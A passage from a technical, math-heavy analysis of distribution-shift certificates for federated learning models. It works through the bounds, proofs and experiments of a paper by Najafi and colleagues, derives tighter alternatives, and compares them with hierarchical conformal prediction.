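$$\mathbb E_{P\sim\mu}[V(P,\rho(P))]\leq\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^KV(P_k,\rho(P_k))+\sqrt{\frac{\log((K+2)/\delta)}{2K}},$$

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\rho(P_k)\leq\varepsilon+R\sqrt{\frac{\log((K+2)/\delta)}{2K}}.$$

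The server doesn't have the radii $\rho(P_k)$, but by the second inequality they are probably among those it searches. If so, the maximum is at least the mean loss at these radii.

To bound the dual variable $\gamma$, the proof next adds $\varepsilon/K$ to every radius, so each radius is at least $\varepsilon/K$. This can't lower any loss, and it raises the mean radius by $\varepsilon/K$, which accounts for the factor $1+1/K$ in the constraint. The optimal $\gamma$ in the dual of $V(P_k,\rho)$ is at most $1/\rho$, so it is now at most $K/\varepsilon$.

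*From true distributions to datasets.* The server picks the radii after it has seen answers, so it isn't enough for an answer to be accurate at one radius fixed in advance. The error must be small at all permitted radii together, which is called uniform convergence. By duality,

$$V(P_k,\rho)=\inf_{0\leq\gamma\leq K/\varepsilon}\left\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_{z\sim P_k}[\phi_\gamma(z)]\right\},$$

and $V_k(\rho)$ has the same form with $M_k(\gamma)$ in place of the expectation. If the two differ by at most $t$ at every price, then $V(P_k,\rho)$ and $V_k(\rho)$ differ by at most $t$ at every radius.

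To cover infinitely many prices, the proof divides the interval from 0 to $K/\varepsilon$ into $L$ equal parts and applies Hoeffding's inequality at one price in each. Between neighbouring prices $\phi_\gamma$ can change by at most $R$ times the gap, which is negligible if $L$ is large. The resulting error for client $k$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(L(K+2)/\delta)}{2n_k}}.$$

With the paper's choice of spacing, $L$ is $K^3R\sqrt{n_k}/\varepsilon$. For $K=500$ clients with $n_k=1{,}000$ data points each, $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.04$, $L$ is about $10^{11}$. The error depends on $L$ only through its logarithm, so it is 0.131, about twice the 0.068 for ordinary losses. The two inequalities for the choice of clients and the $K$ inequalities for their data all hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, which completes the proof.

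### Finding the worst radii

Najafi and colleagues find the maximum by bisection. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so the server starts with that interval. It checks whether any permitted radii give a mean loss of at least the midpoint $t$. If so, $t$ becomes the lower end of the interval, and if not, the upper end. The server repeats this until the interval is shorter than the allowed error, then reports the upper end so that the result is never too low.

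For A, B and C at $\varepsilon=0.04$, without slack or a minimum radius, 0.5 is not attainable, 0.25 is attainable, and 0.375 is not. After ten rounds the interval runs from 0.3662 to 0.3672, and the server reports the upper end, 0.3672.

Most of the computation in each round goes into deciding whether suitable radii exist among all combinations of $K$ numbers, rather than into halving the interval. The paper calls these feasibility problems convex because every $V_k$ is non-decreasing, but the earlier counterexample, $\rho_1^2+\rho_2^2$, shows that non-decreasing $V_k$ don't guarantee a convex problem.

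The feasibility problem can be computationally hard even when the curves are non-decreasing. If client $k$'s loss jumped by $v_k$ when its radius reached $w_k$ and was otherwise flat, deciding whether the mean loss can reach $t$ would be the knapsack problem, in which one looks for items of sufficient total value within a weight limit. That problem is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, monotonicity alone is not enough to show that the server's task takes polynomial time.

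Every $V_k$ is concave, which rules out such jumps. The constraints are linear, so the program is convex and bisection works as intended.

A shift can move a fraction of a data point's probability, which corresponds to putting part of an item in the knapsack. One then fills the knapsack by taking the items with the most value per unit of weight first, as in the division above, where B came before A.

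The server can also replace the search over $K$ radii with a search over one price. For a positive mean radius $r$ and no minimum on the individual radii, concavity gives

$$\max_{\frac1K\sum_k\rho_k\leq r}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^KV_k(\rho_k)=\inf_{\gamma\geq0}\left\{\gamma r+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^KM_k(\gamma)\right\}.$$

In each round the server sends the same $\gamma$ to all clients, and each client $k$ returns $M_k(\gamma)$. The expression in braces is convex in $\gamma$, and for $r=0.04$ the minimizing $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 25. A standard one-dimensional search finds it to within 0.002 in about twenty rounds, regardless of the number of clients.

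### How much slack the theorem adds

For costs up to 1, 500 clients and $\delta=0.05$, the constraint allows a mean radius of

$$0.04\times1.002+\sqrt{\frac{\log(502/0.05)}{1{,}000}}=0.136,$$

more than three times $\varepsilon$. To keep the increase below a tenth of $\varepsilon$ takes about 500,000 clients.

The increase scales with the largest transport cost. For the grey images described earlier, costs go up to 100, and a radius of 10 covers the brighter cameras. With 500 clients, the theorem lets the server search up to a mean radius of 19.6.

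The following figures use the constants from the proof. They assume that the sample has the same proportions as the example, that each client has 1,000 data points, and that the answers are close to the true curves.

| Part of the certificate | 500 clients | 500,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Worst average at radius 0.04 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Increase from the larger mean radius | 0.202 | 0.018 |
| Slack for the choice of clients | 0.096 | 0.004 |
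| Slack for each client's data | 0.131 | 0.176 |
| Total | 0.796 | 0.565 |

With 500 clients, the certificate is more than twice the true worst case. Increasing the number of clients a thousandfold removes most of the first two added terms, but the last one grows because the proof requires every client's answers to be accurate at once. That term shrinks only if each client's dataset grows faster than $\log K$.

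### Fixing the price beforehand

Most of this slack is avoidable. The bound below is derived here, and it requires the server to choose $\gamma$ before the test. Any price gives a valid upper bound in the dual, so for every target within the radius,

$$R(\mu')\leq\gamma\varepsilon+\mathbb E_{z\sim\bar\mu}[\phi_\gamma(z)].$$

The duality proof in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) begins with an inequality of this kind.

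It remains to estimate the expectation. Each client returns $M_k(\gamma)$, which is an ordinary mean loss with $\phi_\gamma$ in place of $\ell$. The earlier argument for an unchanged population, with its single use of Hoeffding's inequality, therefore applies again and gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_{\mu':\,\mathbb W_c(\mu,\mu')\leq\varepsilon}R(\mu')\leq\gamma\varepsilon+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^KM_k(\gamma)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2K}}.$$

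The slack is 0.055 for 500 clients and $\delta=0.05$, the same as for an unchanged population. With $\gamma=5$ the certificate is $0.367+0.055=0.421$, compared with 0.796 from the theorem. Each client answers one query and reveals one number.

The larger mean radius is no longer necessary because $\phi_\gamma$ combines the loss after a move and the move's transport cost into a single number, which is still between 0 and 1. The theorem's proof instead allows separately for the possibility that the sampled clients have unusually low losses and the possibility that they take up an unusually large share of the radius. The transport cost also doesn't have to be bounded here, so the server can forbid label changes outright.

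The table gives the bound at four prices for $\varepsilon=0.04$, before the slack.

| Price γ | γε | Mean of the answers | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.297 | 0.377 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.167 | 0.367 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.117 | 0.517 |

At $\gamma=10$ the bound equals the one given by the steepest slope. The bound barely changes for $\gamma$ between 2 and 5, so the developer needs only a rough idea of how fast the loss rises near the chosen radius.

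The clients' answers don't depend on $\varepsilon$, so a test at $\gamma=5$ gives the certificate $0.167+5\varepsilon+0.055$ for every radius. This is useful when people disagree about how far New York's client population is from Hong Kong's. Without the slack of $0.055$, the certificate equals the exact worst case for all radii between 0.01 and 0.043.

Sinha and colleagues take a similar approach with pooled training data. They train the network at a fixed penalty $\gamma$ instead of a prescribed radius, then certify its loss at any radius. Their bound has the form above plus an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ in the number of data points. It is tight when the radius equals the average cost of moving the training data at that penalty. Fixing the penalty also helps with computation, because the developer can choose one high enough for the tractable case described earlier.

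### Choosing the price from the data

A server that tries several penalty values and reports the lowest bound can't simply add 0.055. At each value there is a 5% chance that the answers are too low by more than 0.055, and picking the lowest bound favours values where the answers happen to be low.

One remedy is to split the sample at random. The server might use 100 of the 500 clients to find a good price and then query the other 400 once each at that price, which raises the slack only to 0.061. Alternatively, it can fix $J$ prices before the test and allow each a failure probability of $\delta/J$. The slack is then $\sqrt{\log(J/\delta)/(2K)}$, or 0.066 for the four prices in the table.

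The server can even search all prices on the full sample. The argument, also derived here, uses the fact that $\phi_\gamma$ never rises as the price increases. Let $g(\gamma)$ be the expected answer and $\bar M(\gamma)$ the mean of the $K$ answers. Both are between 0 and 1 and neither ever rises, and $g$ is continuous. There are therefore prices $0=\gamma_0<\gamma_1<\dots<\gamma_m=\infty$ such that $g$ falls by at most $1/m$ from each to the next. (At infinity, $g$ and $\bar M$ take their limiting values.) Apply Hoeffding's inequality at $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_m$, each with failure probability $\delta/m$, and let $s$ be the resulting slack. For any $\gamma$ between $\gamma_{i-1}$ and $\gamma_i$,

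$$g(\gamma)\leq g(\gamma_{i-1})\leq g(\gamma_i)+\frac1m\leq\bar M(\gamma_i)+s+\frac1m\leq\bar M(\gamma)+s+\frac1m.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, the bound holds at every price and every radius with slack

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{2K}}+\frac1m.$$

The server doesn't need to know the prices $\gamma_i$, which appear only in the proof. For 500 clients and $m=200$, the slack is 0.096.

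| How the server sets γ | Slack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 5, fixed before the test | 0.055 | 0.421 |
| Chosen with 100 clients, tested on 400 | 0.061 | 0.428 |
| Best of four listed prices | 0.066 | 0.433 |
| Best of all prices | 0.096 | 0.463 |

The last row also improves the theorem. Minimising over all values of the Lagrange multiplier is the same as maximising over all divisions of the radius, so a server that queries clients by local radius can also use this slack. The server maximises the mean answer with the mean radius limited to exactly $\varepsilon$, then adds 0.096. It needs no minimum radius and no term for the size of the datasets.

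Small datasets do no harm, even though a client with little data tends to report too low a loss at a given radius. A client like A with a single photograph would on average report 0.37 at radius 0.09, when the true value is 0.55. But if the server optimises the radii over all clients, it can give a larger radius to those whose one photograph is near an error and a radius of zero to those whose photograph is far from one. Across many such clients, this makes up for the low answers. The server would get no such correction if it gave every client like A a radius of 0.09.

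### What asymptotic optimality promises

Najafi and colleagues describe all their average-risk bounds as asymptotically minimax optimal. For Wasserstein shifts, they let $K$ and every $n_k/\log K$ go to infinity. The slack and the extra radius then vanish, and the constraint becomes $\mathbb E_{P\sim\mu}[\rho(P)]\leq\varepsilon$. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier for the radius constraint turns the limiting problem into the dual of the original one, so $\widehat U^*(\varepsilon)$ converges to the highest average risk of any target within the radius. For A, B and C, the certificate would approach 0.367, and no lower number could bound the average risk of every permitted target.

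This is an advantage over the steepest-slope bound, which stays at 0.517 however much data there are. Fixing $\gamma$ at a value other than the best one causes a milder form of the same problem, and at $\gamma=2$ the certificate converges to 0.377.

The result is asymptotic and does not guarantee optimality at any particular sample size. Adding $1/\log K$ to the certificate would leave it asymptotically optimal, although that term is 0.16 for 500 clients and still 0.08 for 500,000. The paper's claim that its bounds "cannot be improved" applies only once the network and the datasets are large enough. At 500 clients, searching all prices lowers the certificate from 0.796 to 0.463 under the same assumptions.

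In statistics, "minimax" often refers to a stronger result, a proof that no method can have a smaller worst-case error, up to a constant, at a given sample size. Duchi and Namkoong proved a lower bound of this kind, $K^{-1/3}$, for some f-divergences. Najafi and colleagues state the optimality in Remark 7.4 without giving such a bound there.

The bound is also optimal only for the worst target within the radius, which may be much worse than the one the developer has in mind. Even with unlimited data, the bound for the brighter New York cameras was 0.67, while the model's true average risk there was 0.5. Adding clients can't close that gap, which would require a cost or radius that excludes more of the harmful shifts.

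## Bounding the share of clients who are served badly

Two cities can have the same average risk but very different risks for individual clients. Suppose every client in the first city has a risk of 0.10, while in the second city 90% of clients have a risk of 0.02 and the other 10% have a risk of 0.82. Both averages are 0.10, but in the second city the model is usually wrong for one client in ten.

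The average risk only loosely limits the share of clients who are served badly. If a share $G$ of clients have a risk of at least 0.5, they alone contribute at least $0.5G$ to the average, so an average of 0.10 limits $G$ to at most 20% (Markov's inequality).

A developer who wants to know more can bound the share directly. For each threshold $\lambda$, let

$$G_\mu(\lambda)=\mu\left(R(h,P)\geq\lambda\right)$$

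be the share of clients whose risk is at least $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.5$ it is 0 in the even city and 0.10 in the uneven one. Najafi and colleagues call this function the risk CDF, although a CDF normally counts values up to a threshold. Their bounds hold at all thresholds at once, so the developer can look at the losses first and pick $\lambda$ afterwards. The area under $G_\mu$ between 0 and 1 is the average risk, so a bound on the whole curve also bounds the average.

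### One inequality for every threshold

Imagine first that the server knows the true risks of $K$ sampled clients. At a single threshold fixed in advance, each client counts as 1 or 0, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a slack of 0.055 for 500 clients and $\delta=0.05$. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every threshold together. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_{\lambda}\left|G_\mu(\lambda)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbf 1\{R(h,P_k)\geq\lambda\}\right|\leq\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}.$$

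For 500 clients, the right side is 0.061. The three statisticians published the inequality in 1956 with an unspecified constant, and Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990. He also showed that if $\delta\leq1/2$, a bound in one direction doesn't need the 2 inside the logarithm, so an upper bound that holds at all thresholds is no looser than Hoeffding's bound at a single threshold. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) describes the result as a confidence band around the observed curve and uses it for quantiles and the conditional value-at-risk.

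Requiring the bound to hold at every threshold loosens it so little because neighbouring thresholds count almost the same clients, and their errors therefore rise and fall together. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) uses this by constructing a non-negative quantity that has mean 1 at every threshold and becomes large where the observed curve is too high. This quantity is a martingale as the threshold moves, meaning that its expected next value is its current value. By Doob's maximal inequality, it exceeds $1/\delta$ at some threshold with probability at most $\delta$.

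### Why each client now needs enough data

The server receives each client's reported loss, not its true risk. This didn't matter for the average, because the errors cancel, but they don't cancel when we count the clients whose risk is at least $\lambda$. Suppose each client has ten data points. If every client has a risk of 0.5, all of them reach $\lambda=0.5$, but only 62% report a loss that high. If every client has a risk of 0.1, none reaches $\lambda=0.3$, but 7% report a loss of at least 0.3.

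With one data point per client and 0-1 loss, the reports contain no information about the share of clients served badly beyond what the average gives. A report is 1 with probability 0.10 in both cities, and it would be in a third city where 20% of clients have a risk of 0.5 and the rest have a risk of 0. So no valid method can certify a share below 20% at $\lambda=0.5$, however many clients it tests.

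The second part of Theorem 4.1 handles the errors by lowering the threshold for each client. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\lambda$,

$$G_\mu(\lambda)\leq\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbf 1\left\{L_k\geq\lambda-\sqrt{\frac{\log((K+1)/\delta)}{2n_k}}\right\}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2(K+1)/\delta)}{2K}}.$$

The proof gives the DKW inequality and each client's Hoeffding inequality a failure probability of $\delta/(K+1)$. If none fails, every client whose risk reaches $\lambda$ reports at least the lowered threshold, so the count misses nobody. (As in the proof for the average, the paper bounds the excess of a report where it needs the shortfall, and again Hoeffding covers both.)

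With 500 clients and 1,000 data points each, the threshold falls by 0.068. For a sample from the uneven city in which exactly 10% of clients are badly served, the bound at $\lambda=0.5$ is $0.10+0.10=0.20$. With ten data points each, the threshold falls by 0.68 to below zero, so every client counts as badly served and the bound is 1.

Much of this loss comes from requiring all 500 reports to be accurate at once. A bound derived here avoids that. Suppose each client has $n$ data points, choose a small $\eta$, and set $t=\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)/(2n)}$. A client whose risk is at least $\lambda$ reports at least $\lambda-t$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. The expected share of reports above $\lambda-t$ is therefore at least $(1-\eta)G_\mu(\lambda)$. The reports are independent draws from one distribution, so the DKW inequality applies to them directly, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,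 for all $\lambda$,

$$G_\mu(\lambda)\leq\frac{1}{1-\eta}\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbf 1\{L_k\geq\lambda-t\}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}\right).$$

For the uneven city with 1,000 data points per client and $\eta=0.01$, this gives 0.16 instead of 0.20. With ten data points and $\eta=0.05$, it gives about 0.18 where the theorem gives 1. The number of clients no longer affects how far the threshold falls. (If the datasets have fixed but unequal sizes, the reports have different distributions, a case for which *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (2024) develops versions of the inequality.)

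### New proportions of known clients

Theorem 5.3 extends the share bound to f-divergence shifts. It replaces the plain count with a worst-case weighted one:

$$\widehat J^*(\varepsilon,\lambda)=\max_{\alpha}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\alpha_k\,\mathbf 1\left\{L_k\geq\lambda-\sqrt{\frac{\log((K+2)/\delta)}{2n_k}}\right\}.$$

The weights obey the same constraints as in the bound on the average, with slightly larger tolerances. By the theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of badly served clients in every permitted target is at most $\widehat J^*(\varepsilon,\lambda)$ plus a slack of order $\sqrt{\log(K/\delta)/K}$, for all $\lambda$. The server still needs only the ordinary losses.

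Without the tolerances and the cap, this program has a simple solution. Only two groups matter, the clients above the threshold and those below it, and because $f$ is convex, equal weights within each group use the least divergence. The upper group can therefore grow by the same factor as a single kind of client. Under chi-square, a source share of $p$ can rise to

$$p+\sqrt{\varepsilon\,p(1-p)},$$

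or 1 if that is smaller. The table compares it with the Kullback-Leibler result at a radius of 0.25, although the same number does not mean the same amount of shift for the two divergences.

| Source share above λ | Worst share, chi-square | Worst share, Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 14% |
| 10% | 25% | 36% |
| 33% | 57% | 68% |

Rare groups can grow by the largest factors, so a share bound that looks comfortable in Hong Kong may say little about New York.

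The proof rests on a robust version of the DKW inequality. Take one fixed target $\mu'$ and count each sampled client with its true density ratio $w(P_k)$ as the weight. At any single threshold, importance weighting makes the expected weighted count equal to the target's share, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. To cover all thresholds, the proof picks those that cut the target's clients, ordered by risk, into $m$ groups of equal probability. A union bound makes the weighted count accurate at all of them. As in the search over all prices in the Wasserstein bound, monotonicity limits the extra error between neighbours to $1/m$. This argument costs a factor of $\log K$ that the original DKW inequality avoids. (Such equal cuts need not exist when many clients have exactly the same risk. Checking both "at least" and "more than" at each cut repairs this.)

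The theorem's proof is missing a step. The lemma applies to a single target fixed before the server draws its sample, but the theorem takes a new worst target at each threshold. The targets that put the most weight on clients above 0.3 and on clients above 0.8 are generally different, and the lemma doesn't cover them all at once. The theorem also relies on the same unjustified cap on density ratios.

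The ordinary DKW inequality solves both problems, by an argument derived here. The worst target share depends on the source only through $G_\mu(\lambda)$, and it never falls as $G_\mu(\lambda)$ rises. So if $u$ is an upper bound on the source share, such as either of the bounds above, then

$$G_{\mu'}(\lambda)\leq u+\sqrt{\varepsilon\,u(1-u)}\qquad\text{for }u\leq\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

and for larger $u$ the bound is 1. The only random event is the one that makes $u$ valid, so the result holds for all targets, thresholds and radii together, and it needs no cap.

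For the uneven city with $\varepsilon=0.25$, the exact worst share is 0.25. Taking $u=0.20$ from Theorem 4.1 gives a certificate of 0.40, and the tighter $u=0.16$ gives 0.35. With the constants from its proof and a cap of 3.2, Theorem 5.3 adds a slack of about 0.4 to a weighted count of at least 0.25.

### Clients whose data move

For Wasserstein shifts, Najafi and colleagues prove a bound only for the average. Apart from one experiment, they leave the share of badly served clients to future work. This section derives the population answer, which is short. Let $r_\lambda(P)$ be the smallest local radius at which a client's worst expected loss reaches $\lambda$. For clients A, B and C with $\lambda=0.5$, the curves from the out-of-domain queries give radii of 0.08, 0.03 and 0.225.

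Take any target within $\varepsilon$ and the cheapest matching of source clients with target clients. Let $q(P)$ be the fraction of $P$'s matches whose risk is at least $\lambda$. Each of those matches is at least $r_\lambda(P)$ away from $P$, so the average of $q(P)r_\lambda(P)$ can't exceed $\varepsilon$. Conversely, moving a fraction $q(P)$ of the clients like $P$ by the radius they need produces such a target. The worst share is therefore

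$$\max_{0\leq q\leq1}\left\{\mathbb E_\mu[q(P)]:\ \mathbb E_\mu[q(P)\,r_\lambda(P)]\leq\varepsilon\right\}=\inf_{\theta\geq0}\left\{\theta\varepsilon+\mathbb E_\mu\left[(1-\theta\,r_\lambda(P))_+\right]\right\}.$$

The left side is again a fractional knapsack problem, solved by moving clients in order, starting with those that need to move least. The right side has the form of the dual for photographs, with whole clients in place of photographs and $\theta$ as the penalty for moving them.

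With $\varepsilon=0.04$, moving all clients like B uses $0.03/3=0.01$ of the radius, and moving all clients like A uses 0.027. The remaining 0.003 is enough to move 4% of clients like C. The worst share of badly served clients is $0.333+0.333+0.015=0.68$.

| Threshold λ | Radius needed by A, B, C | Worst share at ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04, 0.01, 0.125 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.08, 0.03, 0.225 | 0.68 |
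| 0.7 | 0.18, 0.13, 0.325 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.34, 0.23, 0.425 | 0.17 |

The comparison of Hong Kong and Macau, the case $\lambda=1$, showed that pooled data are enough to compute a bound on the average risk but not a bound on the share of clients who are served badly.

The server can estimate the radii from answers it already has, because duality gives $r_\lambda(P)\geq(\lambda-\mathbb E_{z\sim P}[\phi_\gamma(z)])/\gamma$ for every $\gamma>0$. Underestimating a radius loosens the bound but keeps it valid. From the answers 0.10, 0.35 and 0.05 at $\gamma=5$, the server would calculate radii of 0.08, 0.03 and 0.09, and a worst-case share of 0.70 instead of 0.68.

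A finite-sample theorem has to allow for error from sampling only some of the clients and from each client computing its radius from a finite dataset. The second error can be large where a curve is flat. If the loss rises by 2 per unit of radius, an error of 0.05 in the loss becomes 0.025 in the radius, which is nearly the whole radius client B needs. The paper's uniform convergence result for client answers helps control this error.

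For one threshold and one price $\theta$, both fixed before the test, the pieces already fit together. Applying the all-prices argument to the $n$ data points of a single client shows that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, its reported curve is nowhere more than $t=\sqrt{\log(m/\eta)/(2n)}+1/m$ too low. Let $\hat r_k$ be the radius at which client $k$'s reported curve reaches $\lambda-t$. Then $\hat r_k\leq r_\lambda(P_k)$ with probability at least $1-\eta$, and Hoeffding's inequality over the clients gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

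$$G_{\mu'}(\lambda)\leq\theta\varepsilon+\frac{1}{1-\eta}\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K(1-\theta\hat r_k)_++\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2K}}\right)$$

for every target within $\varepsilon$. With 500 clients, 1,000 data points each, $\theta=5$, $\eta=0.01$ and $m=200$, the certificate at $\lambda=0.5$ is about 0.80 if the reported curves are close to the true ones. A full counterpart of Theorem 5.3 would also have to hold at all thresholds and let the server choose $\theta$ from the answers.

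### Guarantees for the next client

A developer may want a guarantee for one new client instead of the whole population. If clients have equally large datasets and the new one is another draw from $\mu$, then its loss and the 500 reports are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. The new client's loss is therefore at most the 451st smallest report with probability at least 451/501, or just over 90%. To certify with 95% confidence that 90% of clients would report a loss below $\lambda$, the DKW inequality requires $\lambda$ to exceed the 481st smallest report. The single-client guarantee is weaker because its 90% is an average over possible test samples as well as new clients, so more than 10% of clients may exceed the limit after an unlucky test.

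This ranking argument is the basis of conformal prediction, which usually produces a set of plausible labels for a new data point. The method scores how badly each candidate label fits the model's prediction and keeps the labels that score below a cutoff. Ordinary conformal prediction requires exchangeable data points, but data points from the same client resemble one another. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) therefore assumes that each group's distribution is a random draw, as $P_k$ is from $\mu$. Its simplest method keeps one random data point from each client, which gives independent draws from the pooled distribution. This is valid but discards most of the data. Averaging over many such subsamples uses more of the data, but the paper could guarantee only $1-2\alpha$ coverage for a target of $1-\alpha$.

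Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, removed that loss. Their hierarchical conformal prediction gives each of $K$ calibration clients a total weight of $1/(K+1)$, divides it equally among the client's scores, and places the last $1/(K+1)$ at infinity to represent the new client. The cutoff is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of these weighted scores. For the first data point of a new client,

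$$\Pr\left\{Y\in\widehat C(X)\right\}\geq1-\alpha,$$

with no assumption about the form of the distributions. The clients must be exchangeable with one another, and so must the data points within each client. Dataset sizes may depend on the client's distribution. If no two scores are equal, the coverage is at most $2/(K+1)$ above the target. In a simulation with 100 groups of five and a target of 80%, the method covered 81.3%. An alternative from Dunn and colleagues, which builds a set within each group and then combines them, covered 96.3% with intervals about 65% wider.

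With too few calibration clients, the weight at infinity exceeds $\alpha$ and the prediction set contains every label. At $\alpha=0.10$ the method needs at least nine calibration clients to avoid this, so A, B and C alone would not be enough.

The coverage guarantee has the same weakness as an average risk. If the loss is 1 when the label falls outside the set, 90% coverage limits the mean loss to 0.10, which still allows sets that always fail for one client in ten. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) also considers a stronger requirement, that the set cover a fraction $1-\alpha$ of a new environment's observed examples with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is close to a bound on the share of badly served clients, though the probability again includes the draw of the test sample. For the special case of repeated measurements at the same input, Lee and colleagues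 strengthen their own guarantee by controlling the second moment of the failure rate. The intervals become wider where the model is poorly calibrated.

None of these guarantees has a shift radius. They apply to the next client from Hong Kong, and to a New York client only if the two cities' clients are exchangeable. A few labelled data points from the new client can help tailor the prediction sets to it, but simply adding them to the calibration data can break the symmetry the guarantee depends on. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) restores the symmetry by assigning the new client the dataset size of a randomly chosen earlier client and removing that earlier client from the calibration set. The method keeps the $1-\alpha$ guarantee but requires dataset sizes to be independent of the clients' distributions, a condition that the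 heavy users of a camera app would probably violate.

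## What the experiments show

Najafi and colleagues call their work mainly theoretical, and their experiments are brief. They plot certified curves against observed ones. Every curve shows the share of clients whose risk reaches each threshold, and they report that the bounds held every time. The experiments include no bound on the average risk and no table of results.

Najafi and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated clients holding real images, which they describe in their lay summary as validation on real-world datasets. Each of the 1,000 clients holds 1,000 images from one of four public collections: CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), SVHN (house numbers), EMNIST (handwritten characters) or ImageNet (larger photographs). CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so supplying a million images to the clients means using each one about 17 times on average. The unseen clients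 therefore have much the same pictures as the tested ones, apart from the simulated changes.

### How the simulated clients differ

One simulation gives each client $k$ its own distortion, which changes every image $x$ to

$$\tilde x=(I+\Lambda^{(k)})x+\delta^{(k)}.$$

The entries of the matrix $\Lambda^{(k)}$ and the vector $\delta^{(k)}$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. Their standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.01 for ImageNet, 0.05 for SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 0.1 for EMNIST.

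We can't tell from these numbers how much the clients differ, because the paper doesn't give the size of the matrix. If the matrix acts on vectors of length $d$, the root-mean-square length of $\Lambda x$ is $\sigma\sqrt d$ times the length of $x$. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values. A matrix that mixes all of them would add a distortion 2.8 times as long as the image, which would probably make the image unrecognisable. If the matrix mixed only the three colour values of each pixel, the distortion would be 0.09 times as long as the image.

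The second simulation varies the mix of labels across clients by drawing each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, with parameter $\alpha=0.4$. Smaller values of $\alpha$ make the proportions more unequal. A third simulation combines both kinds of variation.

Clients that differ only in their class proportions can look very different but have similar risks. If the model's error on class $y$ is $e_y$, a client with class proportions $p_y$ has risk $\sum_y p_ye_y$, so no client's risk can exceed the error on the worst class. With $m$ classes, the standard deviation of the clients' risks equals the standard deviation of the class errors divided by $\sqrt{m\alpha+1}$. This divisor is 2.2 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but it would be 20 for the thousand classes of the usual ImageNet benchmark, where nearly all clients would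 have about the same risk.

### The bounds without a shift

The first experiment tests the bound for an unchanged population. In the main text, 500 clients are tested and the other 500 are unseen. The appendix also puts the population at 1,000, but for the same figure it gives 100 tested clients and 400 unseen ones. These numbers may be left over from a run with 500 clients. The difference matters because, at $\delta=0.05$, the theorem adds 0.10 to the share of badly served clients if the server tested 500 clients and 0.20 if it tested 100.

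The bounds held for what Najafi and colleagues call the real population, meaning all 1,000 clients, including the tested ones. With 500 tested, half of the population curve comes from the same data as the certificate, so even the plain DKW limit of 0.061, which is tighter than the theorem's, would fail less than once in a thousand runs. If the limit were compared with the 500 unseen clients alone, their curve would exceed it at some threshold in about 15% of runs. That would not contradict the DKW inequality, because the 500 unseen clients are only a sample of the population.

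### New mixtures of resolutions and colours

Two experiments with CIFAR-10 use a target population that differs from the source. In the first, every client has images at eight resolutions, in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with a separate coefficient for each resolution. For source clients, the coefficients are between 0.4 and 0.7 for the four lower resolutions and between 0.7 and 1 for the four higher ones. For target clients, the ranges are swapped. With all coefficients at the middle of their ranges, source clients have 61% high-resolution images on average and target clients have 39%.

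The second experiment does the same with colour, which ranges from greyscale to full colour. The source coefficients are 0 to 0.5 for the paler images and 0.5 to 1 for the more colourful ones, and the target again swaps the ranges.

Najafi and colleagues trained a neural network on source clients and used the resulting risks to compute chi-square and Kullback-Leibler bounds. They report that both bounds held for the target and followed its curve closely. They don't say in the text how they chose the shift radius, or whether they computed the losses on data kept out of training.

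One can calculate how large the radius would have to be. The following derivation fixes all coefficients at the middle of their ranges. Let $a_i$ be the source coefficients and $b_i$ the target ones. Both populations have the same coefficients in a different order, so the constants in the two Dirichlet densities cancel, and the density ratio for a client with proportions $p_i$ is

$$w(p)=\prod_i p_i^{\,b_i-a_i}.$$

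Under the target, the expectation of $\log p_i$ is $\psi(b_i)-\psi(\sum_jb_j)$, where $\psi$ is the derivative of $\log\Gamma$. The differences $b_i-a_i$ sum to zero, so the second term drops out of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The chi-square divergence is the source expectation of $w^2$, minus 1. This gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_i(b_i-a_i)\,\psi(b_i),\qquad D_{\chi^2}=\prod_i\frac{\Gamma(2b_i-a_i)}{\Gamma(a_i)}-1.$$

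For the resolutions, the coefficients are 0.55 and 0.85, and the divergences are 1.06 and 11.5, which are large shifts. At a chi-square radius of 11.5, any group that makes up at least 8% of the source can become the whole target, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing.

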